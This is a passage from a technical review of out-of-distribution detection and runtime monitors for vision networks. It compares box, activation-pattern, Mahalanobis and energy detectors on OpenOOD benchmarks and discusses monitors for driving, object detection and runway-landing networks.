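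The convolutional layers provide most of the far-OOD gain, 4.6 points on CIFAR-100, but they lower near-OOD performance by 2.2 points. Adding two more layers lowers it further, from 77.45 to 76.21. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and fine textures, which near-OOD images share with the training images. Limits on these features therefore add noise without helping to separate the classes.

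Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar division when they studied last-layer features. They split each feature vector into a part that strongly affects the logits and a part that barely does. The second part separated far-OOD images from in-distribution ones better than the whole vector did. For near-OOD images, methods that adjust the features before computing the energy worked better on the first part alone. They argue that training pulls even novel inputs towards the known classes along the directions that influence the logits, and leaves the other directions largely unchanged. Softmax and energy make almost no use of those other directions.

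Boxes built only on the fraction of active positions score 95.83 on CIFAR-10 far-OOD, more than boxes built on the combined features, but 72.06 on CIFAR-100 near-OOD. This fraction is a graded version of the on/off bit in an activation-pattern monitor, so the result suggests that activation-pattern monitors are better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of image than unfamiliar objects.

Softmax weighting makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the network usually gives one class a high probability, but it matters more when there are more classes. On ImageNet-1K, it raises the exceedance count from 91.83 to 95.11 on far-OOD and from 75.54 to 78.60 on near-OOD. Without the weighting, boxes do worse than plain softmax on near-OOD for CIFAR-100 and both ImageNet datasets. Henzinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining boxes with softmax, but they combined two yes/no outputs and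 tested networks with at most 20 known classes.

Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors could use the same weighting, since both can produce a score for each class. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not try this, and they did not test nearest neighbours on the channel summaries. Their results therefore show that the complete method works well, but not that boxes are the best way to describe those features.

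The clustering method matters less than these choices, although complete linkage did better than k-means, which the original box monitor used. Using more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced it on CIFAR-100 near-OOD, probably because each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so the limits of a small cluster depend on very few of them.

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use OpenOOD's tuning images, but their ablations use the test sets. They also don't explain why the ImageNet monitors have one fewer convolutional layer. Favourable settings can't account for the lead on CIFAR-100 far-OOD, though, because the team kept two convolutional layers when three would have raised the score there from 88.03 to 90.01.

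### Transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to each other instead of sliding filters across it. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested two ImageNet-1K transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They used only the last block's output for both the clusters and the boxes, so the boxes had no advantage from extra layers.

| Detector | ViT near | ViT far | Swin near | Swin far |
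|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.52 | 86.04 | 76.75 | 86.30 |
| Energy | 62.41 | 78.98 | 73.23 | 81.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.04 | 92.60 | 75.18 | 91.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.09 | 92.60 | 78.34 | 92.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.11 | 90.81 | 71.62 | 89.37 |
| ViM | 77.03 | 92.84 | 75.24 | 93.20 |
| Box count | 81.97 | 90.46 | 81.31 | 90.76 |
| Weighted box count | 82.33 | 92.02 | 83.02 | 92.98 |

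These results reverse the pattern from the convolutional networks. Boxes have their clearest lead on near-OOD data, where even the unweighted count beats every detector without boxes. ViM is slightly better than boxes on far-OOD data. The near-OOD result is the best evidence in this study that the boxes themselves help detection, because neither extra layers nor softmax probabilities contribute to it.

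Plain Mahalanobis also improves, from a far-OOD score of 74.25 on ResNet-50 to 92.60 on ViT, where it scores well above softmax and energy. The ranking of these detectors therefore depends on the network as well as on the kind of novelty.

### Binary activation patterns under another protocol

The best-documented modern pattern detector has no results on OpenOOD's standard test sets. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) adapted activation patterns to large convolutional networks in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. The original monitor's one bit per neuron would produce extremely long strings for a convolutional layer.

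Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to one number, usually its highest value. They then write 1 for channels above a chosen percentile of these numbers and 0 for the rest, so each bit records whether a channel is among the strongest, not just whether it is active. With 512 channels and a cut-off at the 90th percentile, about 51 channels get a 1.

The score is the smallest Hamming distance between the input's activation pattern and that of any training image, whatever its class, whereas the original monitor searched only the predicted class. The detector computes this distance at several layers and combines the results by adding scaled distances or taking a majority vote. On VGG-16, it took 8 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for energy and 217 for Mahalanobis.

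The test follows the OD-test protocol, which uses three datasets at a time. The network learns from one, a second supplies novel images for tuning the detector, and a third supplies different novel images for the test. Olber and colleagues ran 308 such combinations of seven datasets with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The figures below are AUROC percentages for each training dataset. They can't be compared directly with those for the box scores because the networks and novel images differ from OpenOOD's.

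| Detector | All | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: patterns | 91.4 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| VGG-16: Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| VGG-16: ODIN | 86.5 | 98.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 74.9 |
| VGG-16: energy | 81.5 | 98.8 | 95.1 | 86.3 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 50.0 |
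| VGG-16: softmax | 76.2 | 93.7 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50: patterns | 85.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-50: Mahalanobis | 84.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 84.9 | 65.4 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| ResNet-50: ODIN | 85.6 | 92.5 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 76.0 | 88.9 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-50: energy | 82.5 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 65.6 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| ResNet-50: softmax | 76.2 | 91.7 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 65.4 |

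Activation patterns have the highest average on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They lead Mahalanobis by three points on VGG-16 but lead ODIN by less than 0.1 points on ResNet-50, so the considerable margin that Olber and colleagues claim holds only for VGG-16. On both CIFAR-10 networks, patterns do worse than Mahalanobis, energy and ODIN.

Energy's average on VGG-16 also needs caution, because one result lowers it considerably. Energy scores almost exactly 50% on Tiny ImageNet, as do ReAct and another method that computes the energy from modified features. This could be a problem with the network or the software.

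Olber and colleagues compared 16 configurations of the pattern detector for each network, then entered the best ones in the main comparison. On ResNet-50, the accuracy of these configurations ranged from 76.4% to 79.8%. Mahalanobis reached 78.9%, so the choice of configuration determines whether the pattern detector beats it.

A single good setting is hard to find because the best cut-off can differ between types of unfamiliar input. In the supplement, Olber and colleagues compared cut-offs at the 30th and 90th percentiles for one layer of a VGG-16 trained on clothing images. The 30th-percentile cut-off separated digits from clothing with 83% accuracy and random noise from clothing with 67%. At the 90th percentile, accuracy was 64% for digits and 79% for noise. An engineer who tuned the detector on noise would therefore choose the cut-off that is worse at detecting digits.

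Other recent scores keep more than one bit per neuron. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) describes a neuron's state by its output and its influence on the decision, and scores an input by how well the training data covered those states. Liu, Tian and colleagues report better results than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not include this method, so the best method in their tables may not be the best available.

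Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use the abbreviation NAP in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, but their method differs from the binary patterns. They observed that familiar images more often produce a few very strong responses within a channel, and they use those responses as a score. Most detectors lose this information because they read the features only after the network has averaged each channel. The binary patterns and the box scores keep some of it because they use the highest value in each channel.

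### Where the simple detectors stand now

Many recent methods modify the features and then compute the ordinary energy score. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested several of these methods on OpenOOD's datasets and found that how well they work depends heavily on the network.

SCALE, for example, divides the sum of all features by the sum of the largest ones and multiplies every feature by the exponential of that ratio. For the features (4, 2, 1, 1), with the top half counted as large, the ratio is 8/6 and the multiplier is about 3.8. The method relies on features never being negative, which holds after a ReLU. Many newer networks, including vision transformers, have no ReLU at that point, so their features can be negative. For (4, 2, −3, −5), the ratio is −2/6 and the multiplier is about 0.72, which shrinks the features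 instead of enlarging them.

Guglielmo and Masana propose a replacement, RAS, that needs no tuning. It sorts an input's features by size and replaces each value with the average value at that rank in the training data. The order of the neurons stays the same, but every input now has the same set of values. RAS then computes the energy.

Their energy results match those in the appendix by Yahiaoui and colleagues to within 0.01 points on five networks when the appendix results are averaged over the same test sets. Both papers therefore appear to use the same networks, so their results can be put in one table. Each figure is the average AUROC over all near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

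| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.8 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Energy | 90.0 | 80.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.9 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 87.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 84.1 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 81.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 68.6 |
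| RAS with energy | 90.2 | 82.1 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 81.5 |
| Weighted box distance | 93.6 | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 87.8 |

The weighted box distance has the highest average in this table on every network except ResNet-50, where SCALE leads by about two points. It beats relative Mahalanobis by only 0.2 points on ViT and SCALE by 0.4 on ImageNet-200. The comparison somewhat favours the newest methods, because the box and RAS figures come from the researchers who designed those methods.

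Energy no longer clearly improves on softmax. It is 2.5 points better on ResNet-50, nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and almost nine points worse on ViT.

The plain Mahalanobis figures understate what the method can do, because it often improves when every feature vector is rescaled to the same length, as in the box scores. On a different set of trained networks, Guglielmo and Masana found that rescaling lowered Mahalanobis's average FPR95 from 69.5% to 46.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.5% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the feature values with their ranks lowered it further, to 41.0% and 50.0%. But on an ImageNet ResNet-50, rescaling raised it slightly, from 49.5% to 52.0%. None of these studies compared boxes with a rescaled Mahalanobis detector on the same networks.

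Training also strongly affects the results. Plain Mahalanobis has an average FPR95 of about 38% on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 network and 69.5% on the other CIFAR-10 network, although both are ResNet-18s. On ImageNet, its average FPR95 is higher on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 (about 72%) than on the other ResNet-50 (49.5%).

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared the rankings of many detectors across different networks, training methods and datasets. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to the training data. On transformers, the best methods were mainly those that, like ViM, measure the part of a feature vector outside the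 main directions of the training data.

They also measured how tightly each network's features cluster around their class means and used this to predict which detectors would suit that network. They fitted a model on VGG-13 networks and used it to choose detectors for ResNet-18 networks without using any novel images. The gap between these choices and the best possible detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere.

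Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found, however, that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. OpenOOD doesn't measure this, because it counts a misclassified photograph of a known class as familiar.

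## Tests in driving, object detection and aircraft landing

The networks in OpenOOD give each photograph one label. A car or an aircraft usually needs an object-detection network instead, which draws a rectangle around each known object it finds and names the object's class. Each rectangle with its class is a separate prediction, so the network can make dozens of predictions from one image of a busy street.

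### Several predictions per image

An object-detection network can fail in more ways than a classifier. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues list four: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong class, or draw the rectangle too large or too small. A monitor that checks the features behind each prediction can react to the last three, but not to a missed object, because then there is no prediction to check.

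False alarms also add up when an image contains many objects. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of known objects. In street scenes with 20 known objects, it raises an average of one false alarm per image. If the false alarms are independent, 64% of these images contain at least one.

Street photographs contain many unlabelled objects, such as litter bins or a dog on a lead, which the network learns during training to treat as background. A monitor that records features of the whole image therefore stores these objects as normal, although the network has no class for them.

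The same problem affects test images, because an image chosen for its unknown objects may also show known ones. If a benchmark counts every prediction on that image as novel, it records a miss when a monitor accepts a correctly labelled car. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted such known objects in the standard test sets. The paper also argues that better scores or thresholds alone bring only incremental progress.

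A monitor can also check the predictions instead of the neurons. One method in the tutorial divides the picture into regions and records where the labelled training objects appear and how large they are. It raises an alarm when a predicted rectangle has a position or size not in the record. A pedestrian as tall as a bus would trigger it, but an unknown animal labelled as a pedestrian might not, if its size and position were ordinary.

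### A Gaussian monitor for whole street scenes

Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, adapted their Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, a network in the YOLO family, which finds all objects in a single pass. They dropped the separate ranges for each class because the "pedestrian" ranges, for example, would mostly describe the street. A photograph with a car and a pedestrian would count towards both classes, but the pedestrian affects only a few neurons, which vary with where the pedestrian stands.

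The monitor therefore stores one range per neuron for all images and gives one verdict per image. Hashemi and colleagues computed the ranges from 500 training images of Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and set the threshold with 100 other Cityscapes images:

1. Count the neurons that fall outside their ranges in each of the 100 images.
2. Count them in the new image.
3. Flag the new image if no more than about 5% of the 100 images have at least as many neurons out of range.

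They tested two versions, one on each of the last two hidden layers, with 100 images of each kind:

| Images | Flagged, last hidden layer | Flagged, layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7% | 9% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100% | 100% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, both strengths | 100% | 100% |
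| FGSM attack, weakest | 65% | 61% |
| FGSM attack, medium | 92% | 89% |
| FGSM attack, strongest | 100% | 100% |
| KITTI and A2D2, two other driving datasets | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates are close to the intended 5%. Noise with a variance of 0.02 already makes PolyYolo find far fewer objects, but the monitor flags these noisy images hardly more often than ordinary ones. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because the network still finds large objects.

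The perfect result on KITTI and A2D2 is harder to interpret because KITTI also shows driving in a German city. A car with this monitor would raise an alarm on every image from a fairly similar street. The monitor may be reacting to the camera or the image format instead of the scene. Hashemi and colleagues don't report how well PolyYolo performs on these images, so we can't tell whether the alarms would have prevented errors.

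No test places an unknown object in an otherwise ordinary Cityscapes scene. A single deer on the road would change few neurons, by the argument that led Hashemi and colleagues to drop the classes, so this monitor would probably miss it.

They ran no softmax, energy or Mahalanobis baseline and did not measure running time, although one check per image should take little time. They say the largest-logit detector is hard to apply here because much of a street image belongs to no class, and they leave a comparison with it to future work.

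### Scoring each object on driving data

Scoring each rectangle allows a direct comparison of the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis detectors. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (November 2026), Lee, Park and Kang ran these and other detectors on Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. They kept the trained network frozen. One version was trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and another on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs.

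The novel objects came from images in two general photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, selected to contain none of the known classes. The table averages the results over both collections. "Missed" is the share of predictions on novel objects that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of predictions on familiar images.

| Detector | BDD100K: missed | BDD100K: AUROC | PASCAL-VOC: AUROC |
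|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.9% | 76.5% | 82.3% |
| Energy | 58.0% | 78.4% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 87.6% | 56.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 41.0% | 90.5% | 83.4% |
| VOS | 41.4% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| SAFE | 18.9% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| PLUM | 19.1% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

VOS retrains the network with artificial novel examples. SAFE keeps the network unchanged and trains a small second network on its features. Lee, Park and Kang propose PLUM, a modified Mahalanobis distance that uses an earlier layer, rescales every feature vector to the same length, and allows for the size of the rectangle.

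Plain Mahalanobis scores 11 AUROC points higher than softmax on the driving data but 26 points lower on the everyday photographs. The comparison also disadvantages softmax, because an object-detection network discards uncertain predictions before any monitor receives them. On BDD100K, the test included only predictions with a probability above about 0.40, which excluded many of the cases that softmax would flag most easily.

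Object size matters because the features of a small, faraway car differ from those of a large, close one. Lee, Park and Kang give an invented example in which known objects have an average distance of 10 if small and 0 if large, and novel objects lie 2 units further out in both groups. A single threshold for all sizes accepts every large novel object, since a distance of 2 is well below the small known objects' average of 10. The AUROC is 71% when all sizes are pooled and 92% when the detector compares each object only with known objects of its own size.

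PLUM uses real data for this comparison. It groups rectangles by four size levels and by whether they touch the image border. It then ranks each new distance among the distances of known objects in the same group. If the known objects are interchangeable with those seen in operation, flagging the lowest 5% of ranks gives a false alarm rate of at most 5% in every group.

With a single ranking for all rectangles, the false-alarm rate on BDD100K ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups. The rate tended to be highest for small rectangles and those at the image border, which often mark distant road users or ones just entering the picture. PLUM narrowed the range to 2.6–5.8%.

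A box monitor could also keep a separate record for each size group, though smaller records would cause more false alarms, as they do with clustering.

A detector can also succeed by recognising the kind of photograph instead of the object, since MS-COCO photographs look different from BDD100K images even where they show no object. To test for this, Lee, Park and Kang applied PLUM to empty patches of background, where a score that depends only on the objects should have an AUROC of 50%. PLUM's AUROC stayed within 6 points of 50% on the driving data but reached 73.5% with PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the novel data. Part of its success in the second test therefore comes from recognising the kind of photograph. They also cite an earlier analysis in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared once the known and unknown objects both came from MS-COCO.

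### Which layer to monitor

Faster R-CNN has a backbone that turns the image into general features, followed by layers used only to find and name objects of the known classes. Lee, Park and Kang computed the same distance at different depths in the network, with and without the allowance for size. The figures are AUROC percentages, again averaged over both novel collections.

| Layer | BDD100K | BDD100K, size allowed for | PASCAL-VOC | PASCAL-VOC, size allowed for |
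|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early backbone | 53.5 | 89.6 | 72.5 | 86.8 |
| Second-to-last backbone stage | 78.2 | 94.9 | 63.5 | 89.7 |
| Last backbone stage | 94.4 | 96.3 | 74.2 | 93.0 |
| First layer of the classifying part | 84.4 | 88.2 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
| Last hidden layer | 87.8 | 86.6 | 58.5 | 65.0 |
| Logits | 86.8 | 84.1 | 78.0 | 76.9 |

When size is accounted for, the AUROC rises through the backbone and falls in the layers after it. Lee, Park and Kang attribute the fall to the purpose of the later layers, which don't need to preserve what distinguishes an unknown animal from a horse if the network only has to recognise horses. They found the same drop in Deformable DETR, a transformer-based object detector. Plain Mahalanobis's results in the earlier table are almost the same as those for the last hidden layer here, so its weakness on PASCAL-VOC is probably due largely to the layer it uses.

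Hashemi and colleagues placed their Gaussian monitor on the last two hidden layers because their earlier work on classifiers had favoured late layers. The Faster R-CNN results suggest that the end of the backbone is also worth trying, but the best layer for a Mahalanobis distance isn't necessarily the best for separate ranges on each neuron.

In *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz and colleagues (2024) also used the backbone. They combined activation patterns from several of its layers to monitor a 3D object detector, and aimed to make the monitor fast enough for a moving car.

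### Box monitors for object detection

*BAM* (2024) presents a box monitor for Faster R-CNN and tests it on the driving datasets BDD100K and KITTI. The paper's motivation is that competing methods are difficult to add to an existing system because they need changes to the network's architecture and complicated training objectives.

*BAM* compares its monitor only with VOS, not with softmax, energy or Mahalanobis detectors. In Lee, Park and Kang's results on BDD100K, a nearest-neighbour detector on the unchanged network has a higher AUROC than VOS, and plain Mahalanobis has the same AUROC as VOS. A monitor that beats VOS could therefore be no better than a simple distance-based detector.

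Boxes can also support safety proofs in driving, where a high detection rate matters less. Proving that a whole vision network never gives an unsafe output, such as an extreme steering command, is usually too difficult because an image has so many pixels. In the method the tutorial describes, engineers record a box at one hidden layer and prove only that no vector inside it can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. At runtime, the box monitor checks whether the proof still applies. The monitor misses a novel input whose vector lands inside the box, but the proof covers that input too. The output can still be wrong for the scene, because the proof only excludes outputs that engineers listed as unsafe in advance.

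### Finding a runway

The most detailed published test of a box monitor on an object-detection network is in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (April 2026). It compares three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images of aircraft landings. The network, YOLOv5-n, is a small member of the YOLO family. It was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. All the images were synthetic views from the LARD dataset.

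The three monitors use different information:

- **A rule checker** reads the aircraft's position and attitude and flags the image if they lie outside a fixed approach cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
- **An image-statistics monitor** measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags extreme values.
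- **A box monitor** reads the logits behind each predicted rectangle. Its boxes cover only correct training predictions, divided into clusters, a procedure that comes from an earlier study of box monitors for YOLO.

An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one where there was none. To count as correct, a predicted rectangle had to overlap the true one by at least 70%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

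Dario and colleagues report safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost as shares of all images. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong images, and the availability cost by the share of correct ones, shows how well each monitor separates the two:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images flagged | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
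| Rule checker | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three safety gains are nearly equal, but the first two monitors are barely better than raising alarms at random. The box monitor flags images the network gets wrong about two and a half times as often as those it gets right, but misses four out of five errors.

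Dario and colleagues regard the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Three monitors with statistically independent alarms would have flagged about 51% of the wrong images and 40% of the correct ones, almost exactly what the combination flagged. But combining the monitors also adds up their false alarms, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

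The box monitor misses many errors partly because it needs a prediction to check. The network's precision of 86.9% and recall of 78.1% imply about 480 runways without a matching rectangle but only about 260 wrong rectangles. (The error rate of 20.2% implies slightly fewer wrong images, about 450.) The network must therefore have output no rectangle in roughly 200 images. The monitor can't flag any of these unless it counts an empty result as a warning sign.

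This limitation would also explain its behaviour on corrupted images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to every test image at three strengths. The table gives results for the strongest version of each, and the last four columns show the share of images flagged.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Box: wrong images | Box: correct images | Statistics: wrong images | Statistics: correct images |
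|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% | 18% | 70% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Under strong noise, the box monitor flags nearly half of the correct predictions and only 6% of the errors, which is much worse than random. This could happen if noise mostly makes the network miss the runway, since a missed runway gives the monitor no detection to check, while the few runways the network does find produce unusual logits.

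The image-statistics monitor detects most of the corruption but doesn't distinguish the images the network handles well from those it doesn't. In strong fog the network is still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejects almost all of them. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such conditions are rare, and they recommend checking the image first and using the box monitor on whatever passes.

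The study includes no softmax, energy or Mahalanobis baseline and reports no running times. The network discarded predictions with a confidence below 0.695, so every error the box monitor found had already passed a confidence test. A stricter threshold might have caught the same errors, and the researchers could have checked this on the same images.

### From wrong frames to accidents

The landing study treats every wrong image as equally dangerous and every false alarm as equally costly. Guerin and colleagues defined their three measures more generally, in terms of what happens to the system after each prediction. A safety return R_S adds up how safe the following moments are, and a mission return R_M adds up the progress towards the goal. With f for the network alone, f + m for the network with its monitor and f* for a network that is always right, the measures are averages over all test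 inputs:

- Safety gain = R_S(f + m) − R_S(f)
- Residual hazard = R_S(f*) − R_S(f + m)
- Availability cost = R_M(f) − R_M(f + m)

The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The safety gain can be negative because an alarm can increase the hazard.

Guerin and colleagues evaluated a simulated car and a drone in two ways each to see how much the definition of the returns matters. The car drove through a city in the simulator CARLA until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. It braked when a YOLOv5 network detected a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if rectangles appeared too suddenly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with image faults such as smoke, rain and glare.

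In the landing test, a drone had lost its navigation and needed somewhere to land. A network labelled each pixel of a low-resolution aerial image and proposed circular landing areas where it had found no roads or buildings. The monitor rechecked each area at full resolution. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. The test used 420 images, most with added faults.

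| System | What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Wrong frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and time driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe areas proposed | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not measured |
| Drone | Safety of the area chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not measured |

The car's monitor did well on individual frames, flagging 76% of those with wrong outputs and 9% of those with correct ones. But it prevented only four of the roughly eight accidents that would have happened without it in 53 simulations. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

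The loss is so large because one false alarm ends the whole drive. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of frames, independently of each other, would get through 220 frames without a false alarm 11% of the time. Real systems could wait for several alarms in a row, but the car would keep moving in the meantime. With the tutorial's example of a camera that processes ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between frames. The simulated car stopped instantly, so the monitor would probably prevent fewer accidents in practice.

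The drone's monitor removed 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues counted unsafe areas, but only about a third when they scored the area the drone finally used. Rejecting a safe area doesn't affect the first result, but it can worsen the second because there may be no other safe place to land.

Each case tests only one monitor, so neither can show whether the choice of measure changes the ranking of detectors. Neither monitor is a box, activation-pattern, softmax, energy or Mahalanobis detector. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with a supervisor at Volvo Cars, tested a driving monitor that is closer to these detectors because it uses distances between hidden features. That test was also in simulation, not on a road.

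Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors only in a simpler test, on ordinary and brightened CIFAR-10 images. Both monitors used an isolation forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. One applied it to the classifier's features and the other to an autoencoder's features. When only wrong predictions counted as dangerous, the autoencoder monitor had the higher safety gain (0.184 against 0.074) but about twice the availability cost (0.304 against 0.154). Its safety gain was also much higher when brightened images counted as dangerous.

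In the published figures, the monitor on the classifier's features flagged 23% of the wrong predictions and 23% of the correct ones, which is no better than random alarms. The autoencoder monitor flagged 57% of the wrong predictions and 45% of the correct ones.
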